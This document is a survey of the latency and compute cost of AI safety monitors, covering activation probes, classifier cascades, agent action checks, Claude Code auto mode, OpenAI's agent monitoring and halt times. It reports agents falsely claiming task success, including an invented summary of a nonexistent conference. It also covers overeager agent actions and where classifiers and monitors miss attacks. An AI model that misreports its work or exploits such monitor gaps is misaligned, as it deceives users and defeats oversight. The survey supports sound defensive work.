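Lin and colleagues also ran PGuard on a graphics processor at full load. The version that performed best on text raised the cost of serving the chatbot by 3.6%. Earlier guards that read activations added 4–18%, and using a second large model as a guard raised the total to as much as 2.7 times the cost of the chatbot alone.

Like any check that shares the chatbot's processors, this one adds load that can lengthen queues at busy times. The operator can avoid this by adding 3.6% more capacity, which costs far less than a second large model.

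Probes also save memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared them with the common setup, in which a separate guard checks the prompt before the chatbot starts. The chatbot needed 6.5–7 GB of memory with a probe and 8–22.8 GB with a separate guard. The most elaborate probe setup was also more than twice as fast as the setup with the smallest guard. Part of that speed advantage comes from making the chatbot wait for the guard, so a guard that ran in parallel would compare better.

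Storing activations can use up some of the memory saved. One version of PGuard needed up to 2.7 GB of working space per processor, even though its weights took up less than half a gigabyte. The problem grows with the number of probes, for example if an operator wants a separate one for each norm. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a test of two designs for running 1,000 probes in the serving program vLLM. The first stores the activations of every monitored layer and applies all the probes at the end. The second updates the probes' scores as each layer finishes, so it doesn't need to keep the activations.

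### The cost of a cascade

A *cascade* runs a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one on the cases that the first check flags. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e × c₂.

Before they used probes, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two separate classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second uses one unit of compute per input, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 0.333 units, or 77% of the total, the same share the paper reports.

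The first stage uses most of the compute, so replacing it with a probe saves far more than improving the second stage. If the probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic to a classifier of the same size, average compute falls to 0.055 units, a further reduction by a factor of 7.9. Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of roughly 8 for the same change.

The formula fits another of their figures less well. Their new second-stage classifier uses a third as much compute as the one it replaced, so the first cascade should have used 6.9 times less compute than running the old classifier on everything. They report a factor of 5.4. Rounding may explain part of the gap, and a cascade may also use compute that the formula leaves out.

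The same formula gives the average delay if the second stage starts after the first, but hardly any user experiences that average. Suppose a probe adds 0.5 ms, the second classifier takes 100 ms, and 5.5% of exchanges are escalated. The average delay is 6 ms, but 94.5% of exchanges wait 0.5 ms and the rest wait 100.5 ms. Because more than 5% are escalated, the 95th percentile is also 100.5 ms. An operator who wants to keep the second stage's delay out of the 99th percentile has to escalate fewer than 1% of exchanges or let the chatbot keep writing into a hidden buffer during the second check.

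With a fixed threshold, a wave of suspicious requests can also suddenly increase the share of traffic escalated to the second stage. If that share rises from 5.5% to 50%, the second stage has nine times as much to do, and its queue grows just when the operator needs quick verdicts. Some researchers instead escalate a fixed share of traffic. This makes the second stage's workload predictable, but during an attack some suspicious exchanges would not get a second check.

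An ordinary cascade cannot catch anything that its first stage misses. Lin and colleagues showed this by combining PGuard with a slower guard that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. In a test with deliberately risky prompts, the cascade caught 95.16% of the harmful items, the same share as each guard alone, and the second guard only removed false alarms. The published percentages fit a very small test with 62 harmful items, in which false alarms fell from three for PGuard alone to one for the cascade.

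Their test on ordinary instructions gives a better idea of how much computation the system needs. PGuard flagged 0.215% of the answers, and after the second check the system blocked 0.056%. The second guard, which uses more computation, therefore had to read only about one answer in 465. Designers can make the first stage more sensitive so that it misses fewer cases, because a false alarm there uses some computation and may cause a short wait, but does not cause a refusal.

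### Anthropic's classifiers in production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules that allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points.

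That generation used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Some harmful answers look innocent without the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both. This was more reliable but cost half as much again. They then built the cascade of two classifiers, and finally the version with a probe, which they designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

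1. A linear probe scores the exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier and refuses if the result is too high.

Suppose the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below a limit of zero, so the answer continues. The classifier's score can outweigh the probe's, but only if it is far enough below zero.

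Anthropic tested the four systems by paying outside participants up to $35,000 for ways around the safeguards. A method counted as a high-risk failure if it produced answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Compute overhead, previous generation = 100% | High-risk failures | Production queries refused |
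|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The figures for real traffic in the last row come from a *shadow deployment* in December 2025, in which the system classified real conversations without acting on the results. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000, and the system would have refused about 500. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

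The saving in computation is large and well supported. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Anthropic says the refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, which was 0.38%. But the same research team measured only 0.073% for its own version of the original system, and compared with that rate, the reduction is about 32%. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

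One failure in 198,000 attempts is not enough evidence to show that the final system is safer than the earlier cascade. Over the same number of attempts, the earlier cascade would have averaged 1.7 failures, so a single failure would not have been surprising, and even the oldest system would have averaged only 3.7. In about 1,700 hours of testing the final system, no participant found a method that worked on all eight questions. The same was true of the earlier cascade until specialists outside the bounty programme found such methods using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The final system's result is encouraging, but the number of failures found depends on who does the testing.

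Cunningham and colleagues do not report how much delay users experience, in the main text or the appendices. The probe should add almost no delay to the 94.5% of exchanges that stay in the first stage. For the others, the delay depends on how quickly the second classifier responds and whether the service holds back text in the meantime. An operator cannot work out either from the 1% compute overhead.

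### Monitors at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind also uses probes in production, to detect attempts to misuse its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the research behind them. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at a fraction of the cost. A cascade in which a probe passed doubtful cases to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. If the probe costs almost nothing to run, this implies that about 2% of the test cases went on to Flash. Lin and colleagues give the escalated share as less than 10%.

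Long conversations were particularly difficult for probes. A probe that averages its evidence over a whole document can miss a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens. The Gemini researchers developed a new family of probes, MultiMax, that was more accurate on long prompts than probes that average. They also found that probes trained in the same way from different random starting points varied a good deal in quality. Because training each probe takes little compute, a developer can train many and keep the best.

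Cunningham and colleagues explain that OpenAI's monitors for biological risks in GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent also have two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a classifier that uses more compute checks whether it is dangerous. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful intention, so the first tier should miss little as long as the topic is recognisable.

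However, the amount of computation this design needs depends on what people ask about. A service for biology students would send most of its traffic to the second tier, even if nobody asked for anything dangerous. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges rather than a topic, so it can leave ordinary homework questions in the first tier. Its higher false alarm rate on scientific requests suggests that it sometimes escalates them anyway.

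### Access to the model

A probe works only where the operator can reach the model's activations. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet receives only text and cannot add a probe of its own. It can still put a separate guard around the model, or rely on the provider's. The provider, or anyone who runs an open model on their own computers, can use both a probe and a guard.

The software that runs a language model can be an obstacle to monitoring its activations. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), the standard extension points in programs such as vLLM expose the model's final scores for the next token but not the intermediate activations. These programs also process tokens from many conversations in one batch, so the probe must match each row of activations to the right user. A mismatch could stop the wrong person's answer. Cunningham and colleagues found in testing that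 bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through.

A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. Retraining the chatbot changes what its activations mean, so the operator has to retrain the probe too. Lin and colleagues note that PGuard needs new training for every model, even within the same family. A separate guard takes ordinary text as input, so it keeps working when the operator replaces the chatbot.

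Developers can reuse some training data. Li and colleagues trained Kelp for one model on answers written by other models, and it performed only slightly worse than when trained on the model's own answers. Among the other models, closely related ones provided the best training data. Training took about an hour on one collection of 9,000 examples.

### Which norms a probe can check

Anthropic's published results cover weapons, and Google DeepMind's production probes cover cyberattacks. Neither shows how well a probe would recognise a lie or a breach of confidence. Narrow policies also make low refusal rates easier to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their separate classifiers and their probes so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. PGuard, which covers 29 categories of harm, flagged 7–10% of WildChat queries.

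Two of PGuard's categories fall under the heading "Ethics & Morality". One covers prejudice, cruelty to animals and advice on being dishonest, and the other covers hazardous uses of science, such as human cloning. An operator can set a separate threshold for each and choose whether to stop the answer or only report it. Lin and colleagues give no separate accuracy figures for these two categories, so it is unclear whether PGuard recognises them as well as it recognises violence or crime.

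PGuard was about as accurate as separate guards that read text. On six collections of user queries, its best versions reached an average F1 of 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. On answers, PGuard reached 0.860 and the complete-text version of Qwen3Guard reached 0.866. When the versions of PGuard with a memory detected an unsafe answer, they flagged it within the first tenth of the text 86% of the time. Lin and colleagues used fixed collections of examples, and they say that their tests do not show how well PGuard would work against attackers who adapt to it over several turns.

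Like other harm filters, these guards don't weigh one duty against another. In principle, though, probes could supply some of the facts that a rule engine needs. For the norm on medical data, one probe could detect that a chatbot is about to reveal a patient's records, and another could detect consent given earlier in the conversation. None of the teams has tested combining probes with a rule engine.

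## Checking an agent's actions before or after they run

A language model becomes an *agent* when it can call tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. It works in a loop in which it reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes a *tool call*, waits for the tool to run, and reads the result before deciding on the next call.

A complete tool call is easier to check than a sentence the model is still generating. "Transfer $100 to Bob" specifies the act, the amount and the recipient, and an ethics module can read all of it before any money moves. The module also has more time. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two agents whose average run times work out to 26 and 52 seconds per step. A 40 ms check, too slow for the hypothetical robot arm, lengthens a 26-second step by only about 0.15%.

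### Trigger, condition and response

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about agents' actions. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must all hold), and an enforcement (what happens if they do).

Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to their son, Bob. The agent is subject to a rule whose trigger is any bank transfer, whose condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and whose response is to ask the user. The transfer to the son goes through without the agent asking the user. If the agent instead selects a new colleague also called Bob as the recipient, it has to pause until the user approves or cancels the payment. Other rules can stop the agent, run an action the designer chose in advance, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

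The conditions are short Python functions, many of which only look something up. One rule for a household robot is triggered by pouring, and its condition checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. If the target isn't on the list, the rule blocks the action. When a user tells the robot to fill a mug and pour it over a laptop, the robot finds the mug, fills it, picks it up and finds the laptop, but the rule stops it before it pours because the laptop isn't on the list. This rule prevented 96 dangerous tasks in the tests.

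Unlike SLEEC@run.time, AgentSpec has no built-in "unless", so the designer has to write every exception into the conditions.

Checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 ms for agents that write and run code, and 1.11 ms for household agents. Their runs averaged 25.4 and 9.82 seconds respectively, so each check took about 0.01% of a run. Loading a rule took another 1.42 ms. Wang and colleagues report only averages. They wrote 25 rules for the code agent and 12 for the household agent, so the results do not show how the delay would grow with hundreds of rules.

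The rules affected the household agent's usefulness more than its speed. Without them, the agent carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. The rules reduced this to zero but also lowered the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The paper reports a detection rate of over 90% for the code agent, but its table shows that the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs (79%) that the agent tried to run after a risky instruction. The higher figure apparently excludes two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from the test collection's descriptions of the risks, so the rules would probably miss unfamiliar dangers more often.

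A language model can also write the rules. OpenAI's o1 did so after seeing a tenth of the examples, and its rules caught 87% of the risky programs among the rest. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring. o1 wrote the rules before the agent started, so writing them did not delay any action.

### Asking a model or a person

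A rule that looks up a name in a list does very little work. A language model that judges the same action has to read the task and the agent's history, and then write a verdict. Xu and colleagues measured how long two models took to judge whether an agent's final report was honest:

| Judge | Final report only | Full record of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.46 s | 2.13 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.97 s | 3.11 s |

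With the full record, the judges processed more than four times as many tokens. Even the shortest of these averages is over 300 times AgentSpec's 2.83 ms. A person also has to notice the request and work out what the command would do. The agent may wait an hour if that person is at lunch.

A three-second judge is more acceptable for an agent whose steps take longer. Running it before every 26-second step adds about 12% to the running time. If the household agent's runs have five actions each, like the run with the mug, an action takes about two seconds, and the same judge would more than double the running time.

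A rule can limit how often anyone has to wait, for example by requiring the user's approval only for transfers outside the family. If one transfer in 50 needs approval and the user takes 30 seconds to answer, the average delay is 0.6 seconds per transfer, although that one transfer still waits the full 30 seconds.

### How GRACE combines moral rules with a learned agent

AgentSpec's rules apply to particular tool calls, but many moral norms concern broader types of action. A therapist has a duty to protect a patient's privacy, and countless different sentences or phone calls could breach it. GRACE, the architecture from Jahn and colleagues, handles this in three steps:

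1. The *moral module* identifies the morally relevant facts and uses written rules to derive the permitted types of action.
2. The *decision module*, which contains the learned agent, chooses a specific action that fits a permitted type and serves the agent's goal.
3. The *Guard* tests whether the chosen action really belongs to a permitted type.

Their imagined therapy chatbot starts with two rules:

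- r1: information is private → protect it
- r2: the patient expresses a wish → follow it, with r2 ranked above r1

When the patient announces the plan to self-harm in the park, only r1 applies, because the location is private and the patient has made no request. The decision module cannot alert anyone without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The Guard approves this because it discloses no private information.

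A human adviser who reviews the case returns three pieces of information: what the chatbot did (nothing), what it should have done (report the risk), and why (the harm was foreseeable). The moral module turns this into a new rule:

- r3: harm is foreseeable → report it

The correction ranks r3 above every rule that applied in the criticised case, which was only r1. It does not rank r3 against r2, so the decision module has to choose between them when a patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene. If the module chooses to report and proposes dialling a number, the Guard can still reject the call if it is not to an emergency number.

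The adviser could rank r3 above r2 after reviewing the second case, but that correction would come too late for the patient involved.

GRACE's delay depends on how often the Guard rejects an action. If the moral module takes time *M*, the decision module *D* and the Guard *G*, and the Guard approves the *k*th proposal, the total is

T = M + k(D + G).

With invented times of 1, 3 and 1 seconds, the chatbot responds after 5 seconds if the Guard approves the first proposal and after 9 if it approves the second. The agent alone would take 3 seconds. Like the earlier rule engines, the moral module would probably spend most of its time establishing facts, such as whether harm is foreseeable, and very little applying the rules.

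Jahn and colleagues have proof-of-concept versions for reinforcement learning and for language models, and are developing a full one. They say they still have to evaluate the computational overhead and the loss of performance on the agent's ordinary task, among other things.

### A probe that shortened agents' runs

MCAIR enforces a norm of honest reporting. Agents sometimes fail at a task but report success. In one test, an agent had to download and summarise the proceedings of a 2033 physics conference, which did not exist. It invented a summary and reported that it had completed the analysis and saved the file.

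At each step, a probe uses the model's activations from the first step, the last few steps and the current one to estimate the probability that the final report will falsely claim success. If the probability exceeds 50%, the system interrupts the agent and tells it to check whether it obtained the evidence it needed. The system can interrupt up to three times per task, with up to two audit steps each time, and can have the agent revise its final report twice.

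Xu and colleagues tested the corrections on tasks that the agents could not complete as requested. Under a standard prompt with an instruction not to give up, an agent based on Qwen3-8B falsely claimed success in 80.9% of runs without MCAIR and 19.7% with it. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate fell from 57.9% to 18.4%. A prompt with an instruction to be honest, used without MCAIR, lowered the rates to 33.1% for Qwen3-8B and 37.7% for Gemma 3 12B. Adding MCAIR to that prompt lowered them to 9.8% and 14.0%.

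Calculating the probe's score took less than 0.2 ms, not counting the time to copy the activations to the main processor. Such transfers caused part of the delay in the probe systems for chatbots.

Despite the added audits, the average run became shorter:

| Model | Steps per run | Time per run | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3 → 6.0 | 376.6 → 275.8 s (−26.8%) | 52 → 46 s |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 → 4.0 | 128.9 → 106.0 s (−17.7%) | 26 → 27 s |

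For Gemma, the time per step hardly changed, so the time saved came from taking fewer steps. The corrections often led the agents to abandon a hopeless attempt sooner, or to write a short admission of failure instead of a long invented report.

Xu and colleagues caution that the times reflect their correction policy and do not guarantee lower delay on other hardware. The choice of tasks also calls for caution, because an agent that is making good progress has no hopeless attempt to abandon, so a false alarm only adds work. In the detection tests, which also included solvable tasks, 22–27% of the probe's warnings were wrong. Six unnecessary audit steps at Qwen3-8B's pace would add more than four minutes.

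### Whether the action can be undone

The choice between a blocking check and after-the-fact review depends largely on what it costs to repair the damage from a harmful action. If a share *p* of actions is harmful and each takes time *R* to repair, reviewing afterwards costs an average of *pR* per action. A blocking check that takes time *C* is worth its delay if

C < pR.

If one file edit in 1,000 is harmful and restoring the old version takes two minutes, repairs take an average of 0.12 seconds per edit, so a one-second check before each edit would waste time. But if one deletion in 1,000 destroys 100 hours of work that has no backup, the average loss is 360 seconds of work per deletion, and a one-second check is clearly worthwhile.

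The formula assumes that each method finds every harmful action, and that the reviewer finds it before other work depends on it. It also assumes that lost time is a fair measure of the harm, which is often untrue when an agent violates a moral norm. For example, if an agent emails a patient's records to the wrong person, repair work can't restore the patient's privacy.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

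Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time many stopped paying close attention. *Auto mode* replaces most of the requests with a system that treats actions differently depending on the damage they could do:

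- Actions that only read or search files run without a check.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, has to wait for a classifier.

The classifier is a language model that checks actions in up to two stages. The first stage outputs yes or no as a single token and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage evaluates that action again with written reasoning. Both stages use the same input except for the final instruction, so the second can reuse nearly all the computation from the first.

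The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse might lead it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't receive the tools' results, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

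| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With written reasoning for flagged actions | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

About one harmless action in 12 therefore has to wait for written reasoning, and one in 250 is still blocked afterward. The agent usually needs one retry after a wrongly blocked action, because it receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

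The reasoning step removes 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

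Anthropic does not give the delay in seconds. A one-token answer should be much faster than written reasoning, but both delays depend on session length and server load.

### Comparing the classifier with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

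Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers may be more careful with their own work than the study suggests. The study still gives good reason to doubt that a slow human check is safer than a fast automatic one when the person has to answer dozens of requests.

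The classifier does much worse when the user's wishes are unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which the classifier does not check. An edit may be easy to reverse in version control, but if it changes a script that runs automatically, the script may do damage before anyone reverses the edit.

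Whether an action can be undone may also depend on facts missing from the tool call. Uploading code to a team's private storage is routine, but a public upload can leak it permanently. Anthropic has therefore given the classifier information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The classifier also receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved changes. These lookups better inform the verdict, but they also add to the delay of a blocking check.

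### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has relied more on reviewing actions after they run. In March 2026, it described a monitor that reviewed each run of its employees' coding agents within 30 minutes of completion. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

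The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is only weak evidence that it misses few cases, because employees can't report what they don't notice. If the delay were shorter, such a monitor might eventually check actions before they run.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader system that the company introduced after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or unauthorised access.

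OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the agent could keep working for an hour after the detection.

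OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers, compared with roughly 1% for Anthropic's probe-based classifiers against weapons misuse. OpenAI's investigators have to look for many kinds of misconduct across long sequences of actions, which may explain much of the difference.

### What an agent can do in 35 seconds

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can stop the model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

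The number of actions an agent can take in those 35 seconds depends on its speed. The table uses the run times from the MCAIR and AgentSpec tests and assumes five actions per run for the household agent. The figures in the last row are invented.

| Agent | Time per action | Actions in 35 seconds | Actions in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52 s | 0 or 1 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26 s | 1 | 136 |
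| Household agent | 2 s | 17 | 1,800 |
| Very fast agent | 0.5 s | 70 | 7,200 |

These figures are for a single agent. A job with 100 agents that each act every two seconds could carry out 1,700 actions before the output stops. One action can also start a script that deletes thousands of files, and the script may keep running after the model has stopped writing.

The 35 seconds start when a person or program orders the halt. If detection and human review have already taken an hour, the halt accounts for about 1% of the total time, and halving it would save 17.5 seconds, compared with 30 minutes from halving detection and review. An automatic stop avoids the wait for a human decision. But an agent can publish a password in a single action, and only a check that finishes before that action can prevent it.

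## What fast checks get wrong, and what happens when a verdict is late

A check that has to finish before an agent acts leaves little time for judgement. How much this lowers the quality of the verdict depends on the norm. A module can enforce a ban on publishing passwords by examining only the proposed action, but to enforce a duty to choose the least harmful option, it has to compare that action with the alternatives, which can take far longer.

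### Moral theories and computing time

Deontology judges an act by whether it obeys duties or rules, while consequentialism judges it by its outcomes. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) analyses how much computation each requires.

A rule-following agent that has stored the right action for every possible situation can decide almost at once. Neufeld's normative filter works in a similar way. But the agent must recognise each situation correctly, and the stored action must be right every time that situation occurs. "Do not harm others" translates fairly easily into avoiding collisions for a car, but it covers far more for a robot in a classroom.

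A consequentialist agent has to compare outcomes. If it has *n* possible actions and can predict the result of each, it needs *n* predictions to find the best one. Finding the best plan is much harder, because two harmless actions may do damage together. If the agent can use each action at most once, there are 2^*n* − 1 possible plans, and many more if the order of the actions matters. The table shows how long it would take to predict them all at 60 simulations a second, the speed of Winfield's consequence engine:

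| Possible actions | Plans, ignoring order | Time | Plans, counting order | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.25 s | 64 | 1.1 s |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 s | 9.9 million | 46 hours |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 4.9 hours | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 billion years |

An ethics module often has an easier task, which is to judge a plan that the agent has already made. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, worked out how hard this is under several moral principles:

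| Principle | The plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is wrong in itself | Time grows in proportion to the plan's length |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any of the harm | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Its actions and goals are acceptable, harm is not a means to the goal, and the good outweighs the bad | co-NP-complete |
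| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have avoided any of the harm | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No other plan leads to a better outcome | PSPACE-complete |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a program can quickly confirm a violation once it has found one, but no known method finds violations quickly in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder.

The deontological check in Lindner and colleagues' program is fast partly because someone has already done the difficult work of assigning a moral value to every action. The program only has to look for negative values.

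Choosing a principle because it is quick to check can also change the verdict. In one thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Under Lindner and colleagues' definitions, deontology forbids the push because pushing someone is wrong in itself, while utilitarianism requires it.

Reynolds, in *On the computational complexity of action evaluations* (2005), disagrees that deontology is easier to compute than consequentialism and puts the two in equivalent complexity classes. This may not conflict with the result from Lindner and colleagues, because they check finished plans, while Reynolds defines a separate condition that an agent must satisfy under each theory.

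### What worst-case results mean for a real robot

These results describe how computing time grows in the hardest cases. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some problems are slow to solve even though a proposed solution is quick to check. If they are right, no program can check plans of every length against the do-no-harm principle both exactly and quickly.

A particular robot may still have no difficulty checking its plans for avoidable harm. A simple program does this by simulating the plan with each possible combination of steps left out. At 60 simulations a second, the 32 versions of a five-step plan take about half a second, while the over one million versions of a twenty-step plan take almost five hours. But if the designers know that only four of the twenty steps can affect whether the patient comes to harm, the program needs to simulate only 16 versions.

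A problem that theorists call tractable can still take too long to solve in practice. The term means only that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, which includes *n*^100.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion applies to machines that must always find the best answer, which few designers need. Stenseke also notes that a complexity analysis reveals little about a self-driving car's moral competence unless the analysis starts from the car's own capacities.

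### Guards that reason about a written policy

Most classifiers are trained on labelled examples, without the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a written policy and the text to be judged as input, reason about them in words, and then give a verdict. An operator can change the norms by editing the policy.

OpenAI tested these models with several policies at once and counted a text as correctly judged only if the verdict was right under every policy. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model judged 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, reached 52.2%. The original gpt-oss models, without the extra training, reached about 32%.

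These scores look low partly because the test is strict. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were ten, a model that judged each one correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right for only 48% of texts. Still, an operator who needs the right answer under every policy would get it from the open models less than half the time.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the gpt-oss-safeguard models. It gives no delay in milliseconds for these models but says they can take too much time and computation to check everything on a platform. *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has 5.1 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token. At two operations per active parameter, it needs about 10 billion operations per token, including every token of reasoning.

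Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared the accuracy and delay of several other guards. The scores are averages over three tasks, which are recognising harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals:

| Guard | How it decides | Average F1 | Delay to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B), lenient setting | Verdict without reasoning | 84.5 | 64 ms |
| ThinkGuard (8B) | Verdict first, explanation afterwards | 78.6 | 38 ms |
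| GuardReasoner (1B) | Written reasoning, then verdict | 81.7 | 425 ms |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | Written reasoning, then verdict | 84.0 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD (1B) | Reasoning without words | 82.9 | 27 ms |
| REALGUARD (8B) | Reasoning without words | 84.9 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner's 8B version writes about 269 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. REALGUARD instead feeds its internal state back into itself as the next input, usually once or twice in the 8B version, and stops when it estimates that it has finished. At that size, it is about 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate. Liu and colleagues trained REALGUARD from GuardReasoner's finished weights, so some of the accuracy gain may come from the additional training.

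Published delays for GuardReasoner also differ widely. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the GuardReasoner developers' own figure of 26–36 ms per text, while Liu and colleagues measured 425–792 ms. The lower figure may be the total time for a large batch divided by the number of texts, which is useful for estimating costs but not for predicting how long one user waits.

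### Does the reasoning improve the verdict?

The guards in Liu and colleagues' table differ in size, design and training data as well as in whether they reason. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by training the same 1.24B-parameter model twice on the same 127,465 examples. The version trained to write its reasoning before the verdict scored an average F1 of 81.35, compared with 81.42 for the version trained to give only the verdict. LeanGuard, Na's smaller classifier with 395M parameters, scored 82.90.

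Na also tested whether reasoning changed the guard's verdict. When the guard reasoned about the same text several times, the majority verdict differed from the original in only 5% of cases. A probe of the guard's activations measured the same confidence in a "harmful" verdict, about 0.67, near the start of the reasoning and at the end. This suggests that the guard usually reaches its verdict first and then writes a justification.

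An explanation written before the verdict may therefore tell an auditor little about how the guard reached it. REALGUARD uses a separate small model to write explanations on request, which takes about 245 ms. Another language model judged up to 88% of these explanations acceptable, but an acceptable explanation may not give the real reason for the verdict. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines how oversight in general could degrade as AI systems become more capable.

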